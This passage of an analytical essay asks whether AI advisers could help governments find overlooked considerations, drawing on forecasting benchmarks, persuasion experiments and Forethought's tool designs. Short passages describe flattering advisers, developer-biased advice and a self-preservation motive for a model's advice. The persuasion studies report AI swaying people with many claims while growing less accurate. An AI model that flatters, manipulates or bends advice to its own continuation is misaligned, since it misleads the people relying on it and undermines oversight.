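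The historical cases suggest where an AI adviser would help. In the 1970s, an adviser that had read the medical journals could have told UNICEF about the arsenic research in Taiwan. Reading would not have been enough to predict the fallout from the Castle Bravo test, because nobody had surveyed the sea after the earlier Ivy Mike test. American nuclear planners left fire out of their damage estimates even though people were already telling them about it.

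Talking a decision through with a model may also change what people care about. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed list of considerations from the same three models. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. A point about people who live downstream could therefore come to matter less during the conversation that raised it. However, the study measured the priorities people reported, not what they later decided.

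### Forecasts and the questions behind them

There is much better evidence on forecasting, because events show who was right. ForecastBench, a continuing test, scores AI systems against superforecasters by the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model at 0.101 and the superforecasters at 0.081. AI was improving by about 0.016 a year, which would have closed the gap in 15 months.

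It took about nine. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with how people performed two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in the matter, but the point is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

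Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and that forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. By August, 442 entrants had done worse than that price and none, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it. An entrant that copied the price would have finished near the top, but there is no market price to copy when a minister wants to know whether a particular dam will fail.

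Live contests avoid the problem of old human scores. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. The bot team trailed by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 points in the summer of 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points more than 90% of the time. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

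A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so adding more bots made the forecasts worse. The bots may also be less independent than they look. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a forecasting system is usually a leading model such as ChatGPT or Claude with extra software to guide its research. Ten AI reviewers built on the same model could all miss the same consideration, just as the ten hydraulic engineers all missed the soluble rock.

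All these tests use questions that somebody has already written. Once asked, a forecaster can estimate the chance that the rock will dissolve, but that only fills in an existing column of the decision table. Cassi's system generates its own sub-questions before it answers, which is closer to searching for considerations, but its score doesn't measure how good the sub-questions were.

Planners also need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they choose one option over another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

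Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose a dam cuts the chance of a serious flood from 60 to 40 percent in wet valleys, and from 10 to 5 percent in dry ones. Of 50 valleys with dams, 40 are wet, because that is where people want dams. Of 50 valleys without dams, 40 are dry. Floods then occur in 33 percent of the valleys with dams and 20 percent of those without. A minister who asks only how likely a flood is with and without a dam would conclude that dams cause floods.

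The remedy is to compare wet valleys with other wet valleys and dry valleys with other dry ones. Alexander points out that ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but manageable for AI. This method works only for factors that somebody has listed. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing how well AI separates cause from coincidence using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

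AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as did most of the people whose forecasts Todd scored. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. A government that relied on AI forecasters to warn it of an intelligence explosion would be relying on them in one of the areas where they forecast worst.

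### From mathematics to strategy and ethics

The mathematical results do mean that a lack of original ideas is no longer a good reason to expect AI advisers to miss crucial considerations. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he used to think language models were bad at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but changed his mind partly because they had solved important open problems. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he had publicly argued the opposite a year earlier.

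Producing more ideas doesn't help people who can't reliably recognise the good ones. In mathematics, a system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. But suppose an AI adviser produces 1,000 arguments against a policy, and one of them is sound. A human reader who accepts 90 percent of sound arguments and 10 percent of unsound ones would accept about 101, of which fewer than one in a hundred would be sound.

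The same difference affects how AI learns. In a comment on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, a reader argued that AI systems learn less from each example than people do and make up for it with far more examples. They can therefore become superhuman at games, mathematics and coding, where feedback is plentiful, while lagging at philosophy and long-range strategy.

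*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* disputes this, pointing out that AI has also improved at hard-to-check parts of programming, such as writing simple and well-documented code, and that human strategists have the same trouble proving they are right. The essay suggests partial checks, such as asking a model to predict what particular experts would conclude after careful thought, having it play strategy games, and testing its arguments for consistency. These would catch many bad advisers. But predicting experts' conclusions is the wrong test for finding a consideration the experts have missed, and strategy games don't test for this either, because their rules already list everything that matters.

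Some crucial considerations are easier to check than others. It may take an unusual mind to ask whether the rock under a dam is soluble, but drilling can then answer the question. Such considerations resemble mathematical proofs, which can be hard to find but easier to check, so AI's success in mathematics is an encouraging sign that it could find them. Other considerations, such as whether a larger population is a good thing, are hard to settle even after somebody has raised them.

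The computer engineer Wei Dai discusses the harder kind in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*. One issue is whether people must solve metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, before they can trust AI's answers about the long-run future. If nobody can say what makes a philosophical argument good, developers will struggle to train a model to produce good ones.

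MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think a system with a strong record on questions people can check might earn trust on questions they can't. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's test, skill at ordinary forecasts did not fully carry over even to conditional ones, so it would be rash to assume that skill at predicting elections carries over to ethical judgment.

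### Forethought's designs

In *Design sketches* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, outlines designs for three tools that could help decision-makers understand their situation.

A forecasting tool would work like a search engine. If a user asked how good British AI will be in two years, the tool would turn that vague question into several precise ones, look up how often similar things have happened, estimate the probabilities and explain how the precise questions might differ from what the user meant. It could also suggest related questions, which might reveal a consideration the user had missed. This design is the closest to completion. The companies FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen already sell AI forecasts, and Alexander reports that all three offer conditional forecasts.

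A scenario tool would simulate hundreds of times what might follow from a proposed action in a given situation. Simulated governments and firms would make decisions, and a "game master" would judge the results. The tool would report which outcomes were common and where a small change could have changed the result. Forethought thinks a basic version is easy to build but a trustworthy one is much harder, since nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then. If the game master didn't account for gypsum dissolving, the dam would stand in every run.

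The remaining design would automate the work of analysts who piece together public information. A reader could click on a company's statement and see what the company stood to gain from it, with possible explanations and the evidence for each. Language models can already summarise financial disclosures and suggest motives. But the most important facts are often private, and a plausible theory about someone's motives is much easier to produce than a correct one.

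Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) covers a wider set of tools, including automatic briefings that give the relevant facts to someone making a decision. These briefings would help more with passing on known considerations than with finding new ones. In the Medicare case, such a tool might have put OpenAI's email in front of a decision-maker instead of leaving it in an inbox that staff opened once a day.

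Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users, which makes adoption harder. Even if a tool would benefit the organisation as a whole, somebody inside has to risk their own reputation and budget to bring it in.

### What uptake does to the value of a search

The search formula assumed that the planner would act on whatever the search found. Now let u, for uptake, be the chance that decision-makers change the plan in time once the search has found a reversing factor. It combines the last three points of failure: transmission, weighing and action. The expected gain from searching becomes

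q × s × u × L − c

In the original example, q was 0.2, s was 0.5 and L was 300, so the search was worth 30 before costs. If u is 0.2, it is worth only 6, so with a cost of 10 the planner would do better not to search. Searching is worthwhile only if u is above one third.

AI could change this by making the search better or cheaper. If AI raises s to 0.9 but u stays at 0.2, the value before costs is about 11, still much less than the 30 that the weaker search was worth when its warnings were heeded. If AI instead cuts the cost from 10 to 1, even the original search is worth running for an organisation that ignores four out of five warnings.

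s and u play the same role in the formula, but they don't have the same room to grow. If a search already finds half of all reversing factors, s can at most double, while an uptake of 0.2 could rise fivefold.

Officials may also act on a smaller share of considerations as AI finds more of them, because the extra ones could be the hardest to accept. Suppose people find half of all reversing factors without AI, and officials act on 80 percent of those. AI finds another 40 percent of all the factors, but officials act on only 20 percent of these. The chance of avoiding the mistake rises from 0.40 to 0.48. It would have risen to 0.72 if officials had acted on 80 percent of the new factors too.

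### Why people might ignore a correct warning

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the truths that AI might discover to heliocentrism and the theory of evolution, which disrupted the social order. They fear that inertia, vested interests or stubbornness towards AI arguments will keep society from taking such truths seriously.

Refusing to be persuaded by AI can be reasonable. If an AI system can argue well for any claim, a good argument is no longer much evidence that a claim is true. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to deepfakes, whose existence lets people doubt any photograph from a source they don't trust. But someone who ignores AI arguments to avoid false ones will also miss those that are true.

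AI advice may do little to overcome inertia and vested interests. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* argues that leaders often make bad decisions because of conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness, and that somebody is often already recommending the right course. Admiral Burke's complaint about fire damage fits this description. The planning staff did not want to hear it, and an AI adviser would have been repeating it.

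AI advice might still have been harder to dismiss. For decades, the planners could say that nobody knew how to calculate fire damage. An AI that produced a working method in a week would have removed that excuse in the 1960s, but it would not have persuaded Vice-Admiral Colley, who already had a method.

Low trust in AI is also a problem in ordinary decisions. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models performed strongly on decision-making tasks, but the people in the study did not believe AI could make their own decisions better or faster. The survey concerned laboratory tasks in 2025, and a good record since then may have changed some minds.

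### Reasons to distrust the adviser

An official may be right to hesitate before following AI advice. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* expresses the hope that trustworthy AI advisers would recognise an uncontrolled intelligence explosion as dangerous and warn against it, but it also describes how this could go wrong.

One danger is flattery. An AI system that has learned to please its user may praise a minister's favourite dam, as a nervous junior official would. It would then be least likely to find flaws in the plans the minister is most attached to.

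Developers' incentives could distort advice on AI in particular. A company that sells an AI adviser loses money if the adviser recommends slowing AI down, so the company has a reason to train it not to raise such concerns. The essay does not accuse any company of doing this. A government could look for signs of this bias by showing a model two plans with the same risks, one for an AI project and one for a chemical plant, and comparing the warnings.

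A model's advice could also be biased toward pausing AI development. The essay quotes David Mannheim's observation that a model working on its successor is guaranteeing its own replacement. If the model had any preference for staying in use, its advice to pause would be as self-interested as its developer's advice to continue.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to help because they assume customers will prefer honest and reliable models. That is plausible where customers can discover mistakes. A traveller soon learns that an AI system gave the wrong train time, but a minister who approves a dam on bad advice may have left office before it fails.

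The strongest evidence for caution is about persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk by text with either an AI system or a human, each trying to change their minds about a policy. They compared the shift in opinion with that of people who had chatted about something neutral.

| Who did the persuading | Shift in percentage points |
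|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics and were given paid time to prepare. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

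AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted a speaker's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

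*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models and found that the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

If listeners are swayed by the number of claims, 37 small points in favour of the dam could outweigh the crucial consideration that the rock is soluble, even though that single claim settles the matter.

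These systems were trying to persuade, which an adviser need not do, and the listeners had nothing at stake. After five to ten months, AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading does not help a minister who has to sign on the day of the conversation. Officials could ask for short memos, since brevity removed AI's advantage, but people felt they learned less from the slower and shorter version.

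### Problems that leaders can and cannot understand

Which warnings are heeded may depend on a distinction Wei Dai draws in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, in which case they are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy one, until somebody appears to have solved it. They may go ahead despite an illegible problem, which is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. He accepts that legibility is a matter of degree.

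He concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little good or even cause harm, because leaders then feel free to go ahead sooner. Suppose leaders will launch once researchers solve a legible problem, which will take six years. Meanwhile, a few specialists have a 10 percent chance each year of solving an illegible one. The chance that the illegible problem is still unsolved at launch is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. If extra researchers solve the legible problem in two years, that chance rises to 81 percent.

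The argument depends on leaders being willing to wait. One critic doubted this, and expected competition to make them deploy a system even if they understood it had a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe. If leaders will deploy after two years whether or not the legible problem is solved, solving it takes no time away from the specialists and only helps. The record so far doesn't settle which assumption is right.

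Other readers complained that the post gave no concrete examples. Dai gave some in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*. One is that attack may have a lasting advantage over defence, which would make defensive technology less useful than its supporters hope. He felt somewhat hopeless about ever explaining all of these problems to the relevant people, and suggested that future AI advisers might understand them instead.

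Fulfilling that hope would solve only part of the problem, because an adviser that understands an illegible problem still has to explain it to a minister, who may find the explanation as obscure as Dai's. A reader of *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* suggested that the most important illegible problem may be that decision-makers don't realise they should look beyond the problems they understand. A minister who does realise this could ask, for example, how many competent people believe there is an unsolved problem that she cannot follow.

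### Accepting everything or refusing everything

A planner who can't tell good AI advice from bad might follow all of it or none of it. The earlier plan has a 20 percent chance of a fatal flaw, and is worth −300 if it has one and +100 if it is sound. Suppose a free AI adviser objects to 90 percent of flawed plans but also to 30 percent of sound ones. A geologist can check an objection at a cost of 5, and would confirm 90 percent of correct objections and dismiss 80 percent of mistaken ones.

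| What the planner does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Ignores every objection | 20 |
| Drops the plan at any objection | 50 |
| Has the geologist check each objection | 62 |

Following every objection is better than ignoring them all unless the adviser objects to more than about two-thirds of sound plans, because one fatally flawed plan loses as much as three sound plans earn. Checking each objection is better still, but the check has to be independent, such as a drill core or a second specialist. Asking the same AI system to defend its objection in conversation would be a poor substitute, because listeners judged accuracy badly in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

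Suppose instead that the AI adviser is a flatterer, objecting to only 10 percent of flawed plans and 5 percent of sound ones. Following its advice is then worth 22, barely more than having no adviser. The larger loss comes if the planner takes its silence as approval and cancels the ordinary search, which would have made the plan worth 40. An AI objection is a good reason to examine a plan more closely, but planners have little reason to stop searching just because the AI raised none.

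Dropping a plan is also not always safe. In the examples, the only loss is the gain the plan would have brought, but suspending vaccinations at every AI warning would carry the same risks as the 2021 pause.
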